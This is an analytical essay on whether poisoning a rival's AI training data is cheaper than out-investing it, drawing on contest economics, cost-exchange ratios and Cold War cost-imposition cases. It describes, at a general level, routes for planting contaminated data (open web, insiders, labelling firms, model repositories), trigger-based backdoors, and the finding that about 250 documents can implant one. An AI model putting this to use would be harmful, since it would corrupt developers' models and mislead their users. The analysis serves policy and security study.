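# The relative cost of attack and defence in AI competition, including contaminated training data

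## The claim that attacking a rival's AI is cheaper than keeping up with it

Data poisoning, or training data contamination, is the deliberate placing of false, corrupt or manipulated material where a rival will train an AI model on it. Engineers also use "contamination" for a different problem, in which test questions leak into training data and inflate a model's scores. Military lawyers and security analysts have discussed poisoning as a tool of competition between states since at least 2024, and some of them argue that a state unable or unwilling to match a rival's spending on AI might do better to make that spending less effective.

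Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the argument most directly in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025). He wants the United States to corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI, naming China and Russia. It would do this in peacetime, as covert action under Title 50, the part of US federal law that covers intelligence operations. He writes that this is "relatively low-cost" for the attacker, while the defender's burdens of detection and mitigation are "substantial". He gives no figure for either.

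Writers with other aims make similar claims. Hershkovitz (2026), writing for defenders in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, holds that attackers can often do damage cheaply while their targets pay heavily for detection, verification and restoration. Samuel White, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore who favours restraining data poisoning, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoned data is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to remove fully once a model has absorbed it. Their agreement is some evidence, but a claim about cost also needs figures. Related ideas need not involve data. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, states would deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

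### Four premises

The claim that attacking is cheaper than keeping up combines four separate claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Contaminated data is cheap to make and to get into a rival's training set.
2. It works, in that the rival's model behaves worse or the rival trusts it less.
3. Finding the contamination and repairing the model costs the rival a great deal.
4. The rival's loss helps the attacker more than the same money would have helped if spent on the attacker's own AI.

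Conti's own essay gives some reason to doubt that effective contamination is cheap. The surest method he can think of is an engineer inside the rival's programme who secretly works for the attacker, which he also calls the most difficult and riskiest route. Recruiting and running such a person is ordinary espionage and costs as much. Posting corrupt text on the open web costs very little, but the attacker can't control whether anyone trains on it. The low-cost operation and the effective one may therefore be different, and a fair comparison has to use the cost and effect of the same operation.

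Conti's claims about whether poisoning works are more cautious than his title suggests. He tells planners to drop the claim that corrupt data will "ensure misidentification" and to say instead that it may raise the statistical likelihood of error. He also counts on a loss of trust, since commanders who doubt a targeting system may go back to slower human judgement. This effect is very hard to price, and it could occur even if the fault in the model were small or the rival only believed there was one.

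The claims that poisoning works and that defending against it is expensive are in some tension. A rival that spends heavily on checking its data will presumably catch more of the bad material, which limits the damage. If it checks nothing, it suffers the damage but has no checking costs, so adding the worst-case damage to the worst-case checking cost would count the same attack twice. Conti lists integrity checks, anomaly detection, live monitoring and adversarial training (training a model on hostile examples so that it learns to resist them) among the countermeasures that China and Russia are developing, and he concedes that such layers "challenge the viability of sustained data poisoning operations".

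He does not really argue for the last of the four premises. He compares the attacker's spending with the burden on the rival, but not with what the same money would buy in American AI. He may not need that comparison for his purposes. If a poisoned drone fails to recognise a US vehicle in wartime, the attack saves the vehicle and its crew, and nobody has to weigh that benefit against a research budget. A laboratory racing another to build a better model does have to weigh the two, because it could spend the money on its own progress instead. His examples are also military systems that classify images or terrain, which learn from fairly narrow datasets. The essay gives no evidence on whether the same economics hold for a general language model.

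### Who competes, and what they spend

The competitors are states and companies, mostly American and Chinese. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the two countries by far the largest players in the global industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have the largest published spending. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here largely data centres and the chips inside them) at more than $720 billion for 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance to $720–740 billion, with over $210 billion spent in the third quarter. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion over the year and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big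 Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Estimates of China's AI investment depend on what they include. Rhodium Group surveyed 13 listed firms and projects 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of AI capital expenditure in 2026, compared with roughly $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. It puts the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American one. A team affiliated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum estimates $220 billion, about a quarter of its US figure of $840 billion, because it adds $60 billion for training and running models (The Korea Times, *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, 2026). Counting only the capital spending of the major technology firms, the same team finds a ratio of one to eight. China is far behind in money on all of these counts, and some of its laboratories say so. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan,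 2026) quotes the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

A cheap attack might appeal to somebody in that position, though these figures are not evidence that DeepSeek or any other firm has considered one. The large totals overstate what such an attack could destroy. Capital expenditure buys buildings and chips, which contaminated data does not damage. A laboratory that discovers a bad model still owns the data centre and can train another model in it. An attacker can spoil particular training runs, make the resulting models less useful, and waste the time of the people who have to fix the problem. Those losses are much smaller than $720 billion, and companies seldom publish them.

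### How developers make a model, and where outsiders' data gets in

To build a large language model, developers first crawl the web, using programs that download enormous numbers of pages and keep the text. They add books, computer code, scientific papers and collections that they license or buy. Much of the crawled text is worthless (duplicates, menus, spam), so they delete the duplicates and run filters, which are programs that score documents and remove those with low scores. They use the remaining text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. A token is a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

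A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers change that in post-training, using smaller and more carefully selected data: examples of good answers, human ratings of the model's attempts, and problems whose solutions a program can check. After testing, they deploy the model, often connected to a search engine or document store so it can look things up as it answers.

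Outsiders' material can enter an AI system at nearly every step of its development and use. Hershkovitz names pretraining, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new examples), scraped public datasets, reuse of open-source components, model sharing and retrieval when the model answers. Conventional cyber operations usually need access to a protected system, but here an attacker may only need to leave material where future systems are likely to pick it up. He therefore counts corporate competitors, criminals and groups with few resources among the plausible attackers, alongside states.

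The routes differ considerably in difficulty, though. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a planted page then has to be crawled and pass the filters, and it ends up among trillions of other tokens. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of quite different sizes, so dilution protects the developer less than one might think. There is far less post-training data, so each bad example probably has more effect, but the developer commissions or selects most of it, and an attacker needs a way in. Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions two possible ways in, through outside firms that label data and through compromised repositories of ready-made models. A developer who builds on someone else's model may inherit its faults, as may one who uses distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of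 another.

Conti thinks the United States is itself particularly vulnerable, because its military and the industries around it rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

### What contamination can do to a model

Four effects go under the name of poisoning, and they put quite different bills in front of the victim.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Small Wars Journal describes a model that performs normally on standard benchmarks, earns its operators' trust, and then lets a defective component through or misclassifies a threat under conditions the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. Hershkovitz points out that such a fault can lie dormant until a crisis, which leaves the defender unsure whether any given model is clean. This dormancy appeals to a military planner,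 but it makes a backdoor nearly useless in a peacetime contest over who gets more out of a research budget, because a backdoor that never fires costs the rival only what it spends on the search.

A model that has learned a planted false statement or slanted account repeats it to anyone who asks about that subject, without needing a trigger. The error shows up in ordinary use, so users can notice and report it. The damage is usually limited to that subject.

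The economic argument depends most on general degradation, a loss of quality across the model's ordinary work, because a model that is a little worse at everything lowers the return on the whole training run. General degradation is also the hardest of these effects to hide, since developers watch general quality throughout training and already filter out the bad text that occurs naturally on the web. To lower the quality of trillions of tokens, an attacker has to supply a great deal of material or find material that is unusually harmful.

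In retrieval contamination, the attacker plants material that the model reads while answering, such as a web page found in a search. The model itself is unchanged, so the victim can delete the page or block its source without retraining. People discussing "poisoned AI" often confuse this with contamination of the training data, but the repair costs are very different.

White separates poisoning from two other ways of countering AI: changing the algorithm itself, and showing a finished system deceptive inputs, which he compares to camouflage. Neither of these methods depends on the rival's training data.

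### Cost-imposing strategies and the exchange ratio

The idea of competing by raising a rival's costs is much older than language models. A cost-imposing strategy is a peacetime strategy meant to make a rival lose more, through extra spending or getting less for its money, than the strategy costs to carry out. In *Cost-Imposing Strategies*, the American strategist Thomas Mahnken (2014) supplied a general framework by placing the idea within a wider family of competitive strategies. In *Small States Have Options Too*, Mahnken (2016) describes that family as peacetime strategies with limited aims, which try to change a rival's calculations, not to overthrow it. Cost imposition works by persuading a rival that continuing is too expensive, or by drawing it into wasteful activity, and he cites stealth aircraft and the Strategic Defense Initiative as Cold War examples. He thinks it suits great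 powers best, though small states may also have opportunities to use it.

Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, judges success by relative costs, which should be "low for the initiator and high for the competitor" and eventually high enough to change the competitor's behaviour. He advises planners to think in three moves: an action, the rival's response, and a further action that exploits the response. Ekman, in *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, describes a "hardship differential" in the initiator's favour and says success depends on predicting the response correctly.

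Covert poisoning only partly fits this tradition. A rival that does not know about the contamination cannot conclude from it that competing is too expensive. It may get less for its money, but it has no reason to change course until it finds a problem, and by then it may also know who caused it.

The simplest measure of such a strategy is the cost-exchange ratio, *k* = *L*/*A*, where *L* is the dollars of useful effort the rival loses and *A* is the dollars the attacker spends. *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* provides a military precedent, dividing what an adversary would have to spend to regain its original effectiveness by what the imposing side spent. For AI, the adversary's spending would be the cost of restoring the model. But a sensible victim will live with a fault if that costs less than repairing it. If a repair costs $50 million and the fault would do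 $1 million of harm, the loss is nearer to $1 million than to $50 million. *L* should also exclude filtering that the laboratory would have paid for anyway to keep out spam.

A single value of *k* can also obscure how the return changes as the attacker spends more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's first $1 million costs the rival $20 million, mostly to build a new screening system. Once the rival has that system, the attacker's second $1 million costs it only $2 million more. The average *k* over both outlays is 22/2, or 11, but the marginal *k*, the return on the second million alone, is 2. An attacker deciding whether to continue should use the marginal *k*, although a report on the whole campaign would give the average. The return can also rise with spending. Recruiting an insider might cost a great deal before it does any harm, but each further corruption is then nearly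 free, so the average understates the return on the next dollar.

*k* differs from the offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A high ratio therefore favours the defender, whereas a high *k* favours the attacker. More importantly, the 
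 ratio uses the cost of a successful attack, while *k* doesn't require the attack to succeed. If an attacker spends $100,000 and a laboratory spends an extra $10 million to catch every poisoned document, *k* is 100 even though the attack has not changed the model.

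## When weakening a rival pays better than spending more oneself

Even when *k* is high, an attacker may gain more by spending the money on its own model. Economists compare these two options using contest models, in which competitors spend money or effort they can't recover to win a prize. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) lists patent races, lawsuits, wars and promotions at work as examples. In this literature, sabotage means a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's performance, which includes contaminating a rival's data.

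### The threshold with two competitors

In the simplest contest model, a player's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by the total effort of all players. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) describes this model as extensively used. If the attacker's effort is *x* and the rival's is *y*, both in dollars of useful work, the attacker's chance of ending up in the lead is *x*/(*x* + *y*).

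One more dollar of its own effort adds *y*/(*x* + *y*)² to that chance. Removing one dollar of the rival's effort adds *x*/(*x* + *y*)². A dollar spent on attack removes *k* dollars of rival effort, so it adds *kx*/(*x* + *y*)². The denominators are the same, and attack is therefore the better use of the dollar only if *kx* is greater than *y*, or

*k* > *y*/*x*.

Suppose that one laboratory puts in $40 million of effort and the other $100 million.

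| | Laggard (40 against 100) | Leader (100 against 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leading | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Gain per extra $1 million of own effort | 0.51 points | 0.20 points |
| Gain per $1 million removed from the rival | 0.20 points | 0.51 points |
| *k* above which attack pays better | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Attacking beats building for the laggard only if each dollar spent on attack destroys more than $2.50 of the leader's effort, while for the leader the threshold is only 40 cents of the laggard's effort.

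This result runs against the idea of cost imposition as a weapon for the weaker side. The model depends on the ratio of the two efforts, and a 1% increase in one's own effort improves that ratio about as much as a 1% cut in the rival's. For the laggard, 1% of its own effort is $400,000, while 1% of the leader's is $1 million. Because its own effort is smaller, the laggard can improve the ratio more cheaply by adding to it than by cutting the leader's. This fits Mahnken's view that cost imposition suits great powers best.

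*Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* treats any cost ratio above 1 as viable, but that test doesn't show whether attacking is a better use of money than spending it on oneself. The laggard would pass with a *k* of 2 even though it would have done better to spend the money on itself, and the leader would fail with a *k* of 0.5 even though attacking was the better choice.

Spending estimates for China and the United States give rough thresholds for the real competition. If Chinese effort is 15–20% of American effort, as in Rhodium Group's comparison of the two build-outs, a Chinese attack needs a *k* of between 5 and 6.7. The China Finance 40 Forum team's broader count lowers this to 3.8, and its narrow count of technology firms raises it to 8. An American attack would need a *k* of between 0.13 and 0.26. Investment, used here to measure effort, is a crude measure. *AI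 Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model in which nations build up AI capacity while adversaries try to degrade it, goes further and assumes that a nation's power depends on its total computing capability, which would mean that contaminated data hardly matters.

The condition looks more favourable to small competitors when stated in percentages. An attack is worthwhile if it removes a larger percentage of the rival's effort than it uses of the attacker's own. An attack costing $1 million takes 2.5% of the laggard's budget, so it must spoil more than 2.5% of the leader's work, whatever the leader's size. This matters if damage grows with the size of the victim, as it would if the same planted fault spoiled the same share of any training run. The 250-document result is a sign that something similar may happen, though only for backdoors.

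Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, describes a more general version of the model that raises each side's effort to a power *m*, which controls how decisively the bigger spender wins. With two competitors, *m* cancels, so the threshold is still *y*/*x*. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of attack and defence in cybersecurity, relies on a similar cancellation, but it compares an attacker's AI spending with a defender's rather than two uses of the attacker's money. In that model, the defender's own investment raises the attacker's marginal return, so an initial advantage for the defender can erode.

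The assumption that *k* stays constant matters much more. Suppose the laggard has a fixed $40 million to divide between building and attacking, and every dollar spent on attack removes $3 of the leader's effort. If the laggard moves $10 million into attack, it has $30 million against the leader's $70 million, and its chance rises from 29% to 30%. If it moves $30 million, each side has $10 million and its chance is 50%. Under the model, the laggard should continue until almost nothing is left on either side. No real laboratory would do that, because the marginal *k* would presumably fall long before then. An attacker should stop when the marginal *k* falls to the threshold.

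### Several rivals, and the gain to bystanders

With more than two competitors, *y* becomes the combined effort of everyone except the attacker. If total effort is *T*, attacking a rival is better than adding to one's own effort only if *k* exceeds (*T* − *x*)/*x*. For *n* equal competitors this threshold is *n* − 1, so with five equal laboratories *k* must be above 4.

With more than two competitors, the threshold rises because the attacker no longer keeps the whole benefit. If three laboratories each put in 100 units of effort and one destroys 30 of another's units, the victim's chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 25.9%. The attacker's chance rises to 37.0%, but so does the third laboratory's, although it spent nothing on the attack. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon for this reason. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*,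 explains what Konrad named the dispersion effect, in which a player keeps the gain from improving its own work but shares the gain from weakening a rival with the other competitors.

A government and a company may count their competitors differently. A government that cares only whether its own country leads may regard all of its laboratories as one side and all foreign ones as the other. It loses nothing when one of its own firms benefits from an attack by another, so the two-sided threshold applies. A company is in a worse position because an attack on one rival also helps the others. If a Chinese developer damaged one American laboratory, the other American laboratories and the developer's competitors in China would also gain.

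Contamination on the open web may avoid part of this problem, since several developers crawl the same pages. If all competitors are equal and a dollar of planted material removes *k* dollars' worth of effort from each rival, the threshold for *k* falls back to 1. But the attacker has to keep the material out of its own training data, because if every competitor loses the same percentage of its effort, nobody's chance of leading changes.

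There is little evidence on whether people sabotage less in larger fields. Chowdhury and Gürtler call the argument theoretically robust but cite one experiment, by Harbring and Irlenbusch, that found no effect of group size. In that experiment, each act of sabotage reduced the output of all opponents at once, so there were no unharmed rivals to share the benefit, which is the reason to expect less sabotage in larger fields. The result is therefore more relevant to open-web contamination than to an attack on a single laboratory.

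### Other ways of winning

Dividing one side's effort by the total is a modelling choice, and it oddly implies that a side that spends nothing loses everything, even to an opponent who spends a dollar. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two efforts decides the outcome, so 100 against 40 gives the same result as 160 against 100. With two players, adding a dollar to one's own effort then has the same effect as removing a dollar from the rival's. Weakening the rival is therefore the better use of a dollar for either player when *k* > 1, as in the military benchmark.

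In Amegashie's two-player model, a unit of sabotage costs as much as a unit of productive effort and removes exactly one unit of the rival's output. The players are indifferent between the two, and the model determines only their total spending on both. That total equals what they would have spent on productive effort if sabotage were impossible, so each unit of sabotage replaces one unit of productive effort.

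With three or more players, the difference form can reverse the leader's advantage. Hirshleifer's formula for many players implies that attacking is the better choice if *k* exceeds the attacker's chance of losing divided by the victim's chance of winning. Suppose one laboratory has an 80% chance of winning and two others have 10% each. A laggard attacking the leader needs a *k* above 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, while the leader attacking a laggard needs a *k* above 0.2/0.1, or 2. With the ratio form and the same chances, the thresholds would be 9 for the laggard and 0.25 for the leader.

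Much therefore depends on which form describes AI better, and it isn't obvious that either describes it well. Hirshleifer associates the ratio form with clashes under near-ideal conditions, where there is full information and no refuge, and the difference form with cases where information is poor and the loser has some refuge. The second description sounds more like AI, where a developer that falls behind can keep some customers or copy published methods. But Ewerhart and Sun show in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that under the difference form, when luck plays more than a small part in the outcome, at most one player makes any effort. That is hard to reconcile with AI, where several companies are spending enormous sums at the same time.

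The attacker may be seeking security rather than trying to win a contest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a competing economy's security as its own AI capability minus a coefficient ψ times its rival's. The paper uses this model to argue that rivals will neglect safety, but the model also gives a threshold above which attack pays better than spending at home. If a dollar of effort buys the same capability on both sides, a dollar spent at home is worth 1 and a dollar spent on attack is worth ψ*k*, so attack pays better when *k* exceeds 1/ψ. For a country that minds its rival's progress half as much as it values its own (ψ = 1/2), *k* must be above 2, whether the country is ahead or behind.

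When ψ = 0, attack is worth nothing at any *k*. A hospital group that needs a model to read scans, or a government that wants to automate its tax office, gets no closer to its goal when someone else's model gets worse. Much of the value of AI is of this sort, so a strategist who describes the whole field as a race will overstate the benefit of sabotage.

At the opposite extreme, a state may care only that its rival never builds a certain system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of threatened sabotage, in which model poisoning is one step in an escalation that extends to destroying data centres. The regime is meant to keep dangerous systems from existing. Spending on one's own AI doesn't serve that purpose, so no threshold for *k* applies. The state only has to decide whether preventing the system is worth the expense and any retaliation. The regime is a poor model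 for a competitor who wants to get ahead because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes, mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

### A rival that can replace what it lost

The analysis so far assumes that a rival doesn't replace the effort it loses. But a rival with spare money can hire more people or rerun the training. If it restores 80% of what it lost, only a fifth of the damage affects the race, and the laggard's threshold rises from 2.5 to 12.5.

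A rival may well restore everything it loses in an attack, because a one-off loss, such as a spoiled training run, does not change what the next dollar of effort would earn. If the rival judged $100 million of effort worthwhile before the attack, it has the same reason to want $100 million of effort afterwards, as long as it can find the money. It ends up with less money and is set back only by the time it needed to recover. The largest American companies are presumably better able to recover this way than anyone who would attack them.

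An attack that makes every unit of effort more expensive, such as one that forces a rival to screen all incoming documents permanently, has a different effect. If two equal competitors adjust their spending as the ratio model predicts, and one side's effort becomes 10% more expensive, the victim spends almost exactly what it spent before but gets about 9% less effort. The attacker's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, and the victim no longer finds it worthwhile to replace the lost effort. A contaminator seeking a lasting advantage would therefore do better to raise the rival's ongoing costs than to spoil one model, even if the spoiled model cost the rival more.

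Lost time is the exception, because more spending can't always make up for it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies firms that have agreed to slow down in a race where each firm's research adds to a shared risk of disaster. The longer a firm takes to respond to a rival that breaks the agreement, the larger the lead the rival can build. The paper is not about contaminated data, but a similar delay would occur if a laboratory trained on bad material for months before noticing. Those months could help an attacker close behind the laboratory, but would be of little use to one several years behind.

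### Raising rivals' costs in a market

Economists who study competition law came separately to the idea of raising a rival's costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the money later. A large predator loses more than its smaller victim while the price war lasts. A firm that raises its rival's costs avoids these losses. The rival cuts its output straight away, and the firm can raise its own price or take a larger share of the market even if the rival never leaves.

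Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The strategy pays when the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. A compulsory product standard, for example, may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The paper also cites an industry-wide wage contract, which raised costs for everyone but hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones. Polluting the public web might work in a similar way, since a large developer can spread the cost of a good filter over more training.

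The dominant firm gains through higher prices, so its gain depends on how customers respond to them. If customers will pay almost any price, a rise in the fringe's costs passes through to the price, but if they leave when the price goes up, the dominant firm gains nothing. AI sellers whose customers can switch to a free model are closer to the second case. The fringe firms' profits may also rise, because they too sell at the higher price, and a strategy meant to weaken them would then have failed.

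In the 1983 model, as in the ratio contest, the stronger side has the easier task. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) later showed that raising rivals' costs does not necessarily require market power, so smaller firms may also be able to do it. According to *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak), the traditional theory deals with variable costs, which grow with output. Repairing a single contaminated model is closer to a fixed cost, so the older results don't apply to it directly.

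### Who sabotages whom

The evidence on actual behaviour fits the simple threshold poorly. Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that saboteurs usually target their ablest rivals, and in several of the studies weaker competitors do most of the sabotage. Balafoutas and colleagues examined 1,422 fights at the judo world championships, counting penalised moves that hinder an opponent's attack as sabotage. Lower-ranked fighters used these moves more often, especially against higher-ranked opponents. Deutscher and colleagues found that sabotage in German professional football also tended to target the stronger side.

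Deutscher and colleagues also offer an explanation. They suppose that abler competitors get more from each unit of productive effort, whereas the calculation above assumed that a dollar a competitor spends on its own work always buys a dollar of useful effort. If it buys the laggard only 30 cents' worth, the threshold falls from 2.5 to 0.75, and attacking becomes worthwhile at a much lower *k*. A laboratory that has money but can't buy more advanced chips, because of export controls for instance, is in roughly this position. This lower return on productive spending is a better argument for sabotage by the weaker side than the gap in budgets.

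Attacks also seem more likely when rivals are closely matched. In a study of 9,646 British horse races from 2010, Brown and Chowdhury found more interference by jockeys in races where better horses carried extra weight to even out the field than in races where they didn't. In Spanish football, the risk of a sending-off was generally lower when one team was well ahead. The ratio model gives the same pattern. For a given rival effort, removing a dollar of it adds most to the attacker's chance of winning when the two sides are equal. It adds little when the attacker is far behind, or so far ahead that it is already likely to win.

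Not all results show that weaker players are the ones who sabotage. In an experiment by Harbring and colleagues, high-ability players sabotaged one another more than they sabotaged low-ability players. Amegashie describes a model of a knockout tournament in which the strongest player may be the only one to sabotage, because it has the most to gain from choosing its next opponent.

Larger prizes bring more sabotage in most of these studies. Spanish teams committed more fouls after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. In one of Amegashie's own models, players put all their effort into productive work while the prize is small, but once the prize passes a certain value, any additional effort goes into sabotage. This prediction is worrying for the AI industry, where the expected prize keeps growing, but the model assumes that players are identical and choose their level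 of sabotage before their productive effort.

None of this evidence measures *k*. Outside sport, it comes mostly from laboratories and surveys because, as Amegashie notes, people usually hide sabotage. A foul in judo brings a penalty at most and affects the opponent directly and at once, whereas a contaminated document may never reach the model. The sporting studies help show who has a motive for sabotage, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a state or company could act on that motive at a worthwhile cost.

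## What earlier efforts to raise a rival's costs achieved

Governments have tried to raise one another's costs for at least a century, mostly with weapons. Cost figures for both sides are available for a few of these attempts, which also show how often a rival responded as the planners hoped.

### American bombers and Soviet air defence

Advocates of cost imposition most often cite the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences. The idea owes much to Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, RAND Corporation analysts who studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending. According to NIPP (2024), an American defence policy institute, they concluded that the German invasion had predisposed the Soviets to invest heavily in defending their territory against air attack. The Soviet Union also had a separate air defence service, which held a preeminent position in its military. In a 1972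 RAND study, Marshall argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a protracted contest. From 1973 he ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and rival strengths over the long term.

American planners could conclude that if they kept building bombers, the Soviets would presumably keep paying for radars, missiles and interceptor aircraft along a 12,000-mile border, and would have less money for weapons that could reach the United States. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already cited cost imposition in January 1966 as part of his case for buying bombers. Three authors at CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, later credited the B-1 bomber with shifting Soviet money from offensive forces to air defence.

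The Soviets bought a great deal of air defence. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, counts over 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major aircraft systems, many of them useful only for interception. The Pentagon estimated that the missiles alone cost $120 billion.

Ekman also added up American spending, which accounts of this case seldom mention. Initial procurement of the bombers and their tankers, from the B-47 to the B-2, cost about $128 billion in 1987 dollars. Dividing the Soviet figure by the American one gives a *k* of about 0.94, but the Soviet figure excludes aircraft, guns and radars, and the American one excludes modernisation, crews, bases and operations. The United States also wanted bombers for nuclear deterrence and would have bought many of them anyway, so it would be unfair to count the whole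 $128 billion as spending on cost imposition. Ekman settles on "qualified success", pending better accounts, and quotes an admission in a 2012 volume edited by Mahnken that there has been "no detailed case study of this interaction".

It is also unclear how much of the Soviet spending the bombers caused. Ekman concedes that the Soviets might have spent the money anyway, because their air defence command was powerful and had its own interests. They began building up that command in the late 1940s, before most of these bombers existed. They certainly had American air power in mind, but it is harder to show that they would have spent much less if the United States had bought fewer bombers or had never built the B-1. If they would have spent nine-tenths of the $120 billion anyway, the bombers caused only $12 billion of it.

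The diagnosis by Loftus and Marshall therefore supports both sides of the argument. A rival with a strong habit is a good target for the strategy because it is easier to predict. But the stronger the habit, the less of the resulting expense an outsider can claim to have caused.

The last round of the contest, over stealth aircraft, may have cost the Soviets fairly little. RAND's *Soviet strategic air defense*, written when Gorbachev was in power, describes thirty years of work on systems that had good prospects against low-flying bombers, though not against those with a very small radar signature. Research into countering stealth did not necessarily need much money at first. The large expense would come if the Soviets bought the resulting weapons, and civilian analysts close to Gorbachev had begun to attack the whole idea of strategic air defence. The Soviet Union collapsed before it became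 clear whether it would buy the weapons or abandon the effort.

Ekman finds similar accounting problems in an older success story, Britain's naval competition with Germany before 1914. Britain developed the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in secret, and its rivals had to halt their shipbuilding programmes and redesign their ships. Germany also had to alter the Kiel Canal to fit the larger vessels. But Britain had the largest fleet of older ships, so it also made many of its own ships obsolete. It retired 150 of them, and each replacement cost up to 30% more than a ship of the previous class. At least one assessment found that the two countries devoted equivalent resources to naval modernisation.

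### Missile defence and the price of one more warhead

The United States would have had to pay for missile defence, and its analysts worked out beforehand what that would involve. In the 1960s the US Army proposed Nike-X, which would protect major cities with short-range Sprint interceptors. Its planners assumed that the Soviets would fire two missiles at each target, with each missile carrying one warhead and nine decoys. Radar would detect 20 objects per target, and firing two interceptors at each object would take 40 interceptors. On those assumptions, the system appeared to save many lives at a reasonable price.

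Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later wrote the memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, noticed that the Soviets could choose their targets after the United States had placed its interceptors, and that nobody in Washington would know what they had chosen. They could ignore the defended cities and hit smaller ones, or concentrate their missiles on a few cities and overwhelm the defences there.

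Robert Prim and Thornton Read, researchers at Bell Labs, had worked out how to plan for such an attacker in 1957. In their theory, the interceptors around a city determine how many warheads it takes to destroy it. If a large city would take few warheads to destroy, the defender should move interceptors there from places where an attack would do less damage per warhead. The defender continues until an attack on any defended city would do about the same damage per warhead, and leaves undefended any place too small for a warhead to do that much damage. The attacker then gains nothing by switching targets, and the defender can calculate the worst damage that an attack of a given size could do.

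Added warheads can cost less than the defence needed to offset them. Suppose a country has ten equal-sized cities, and each interceptor stops exactly one warhead but protects only the city where it stands. If a city has four interceptors, the fifth warhead aimed at it will hit.

| Cities the defender will accept losing | Interceptors needed against 9 warheads | Interceptors needed against 19 warheads | Extra interceptors per extra warhead |
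|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 190 | 10 |
| One | 40 | 90 | 5 |
| Four | 10 | 30 | 2 |

The attacker can send its extra warheads to any city, and the defender, who doesn't know which, has to strengthen all ten. The ratio in dollars also depends on what each weapon costs. If an interceptor cost a tenth as much as a warhead and its missile, even a perfect defence would only match the attacker's extra spending. Real interceptors also miss. If each has a 50% chance of stopping a single incoming warhead, the first raises the city's chance of survival from zero to 50%, but the second raises it only to 75%.

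In Kent's calculations, restoring the original level of protection always cost more than the extra missiles that had reduced it. Accounts of the ratio differ widely. In one, the United States would have had to spend $1.70 for every Soviet dollar to save 90% of its population, or $6 after correcting for the real value of the rouble. Another puts the ratio for Nike-X at 20 to 1. McNamara accepted the conclusion and turned against large-scale missile defence, so the United States avoided a contest in which it would have had to outspend the Soviet Union. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

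Only part of this reasoning applies to contaminated data. Nike-X needed separate interceptors for every city, but a developer can run the same filter over all the documents it collects. Adding contaminated documents in one place therefore doesn't necessarily force the developer to buy more protection everywhere else.

The United States also acted on the same reasoning in the attacker's role. McNamara chose to put several independently aimed warheads on each of many American missiles to counter the missile defences he expected the Soviets to build. Ekman cites this as a choice whose effect was far from what was intended, because it created an incentive to strike first in a crisis that took more than 30 years to remedy.

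Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's chief arms control negotiator, made the cost comparison an explicit test in a speech in February 1985. A missile defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". The third requirement meant that the Soviets had to spend more than a dollar to offset each additional dollar of American defence. If they could spend less, they could keep adding missiles and win the arms race. In terms of the cost-exchange ratio, the marginal *k* of additional Soviet missiles had to be below 1. Congress later wrote Nitze's criteria into law.

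Critics objected that this test ignores the cost of getting started. A basic system might bankrupt a country even if each later addition to it were cheap. The test also matters less for a small defence against accidental launches, since nobody is trying to overwhelm it.

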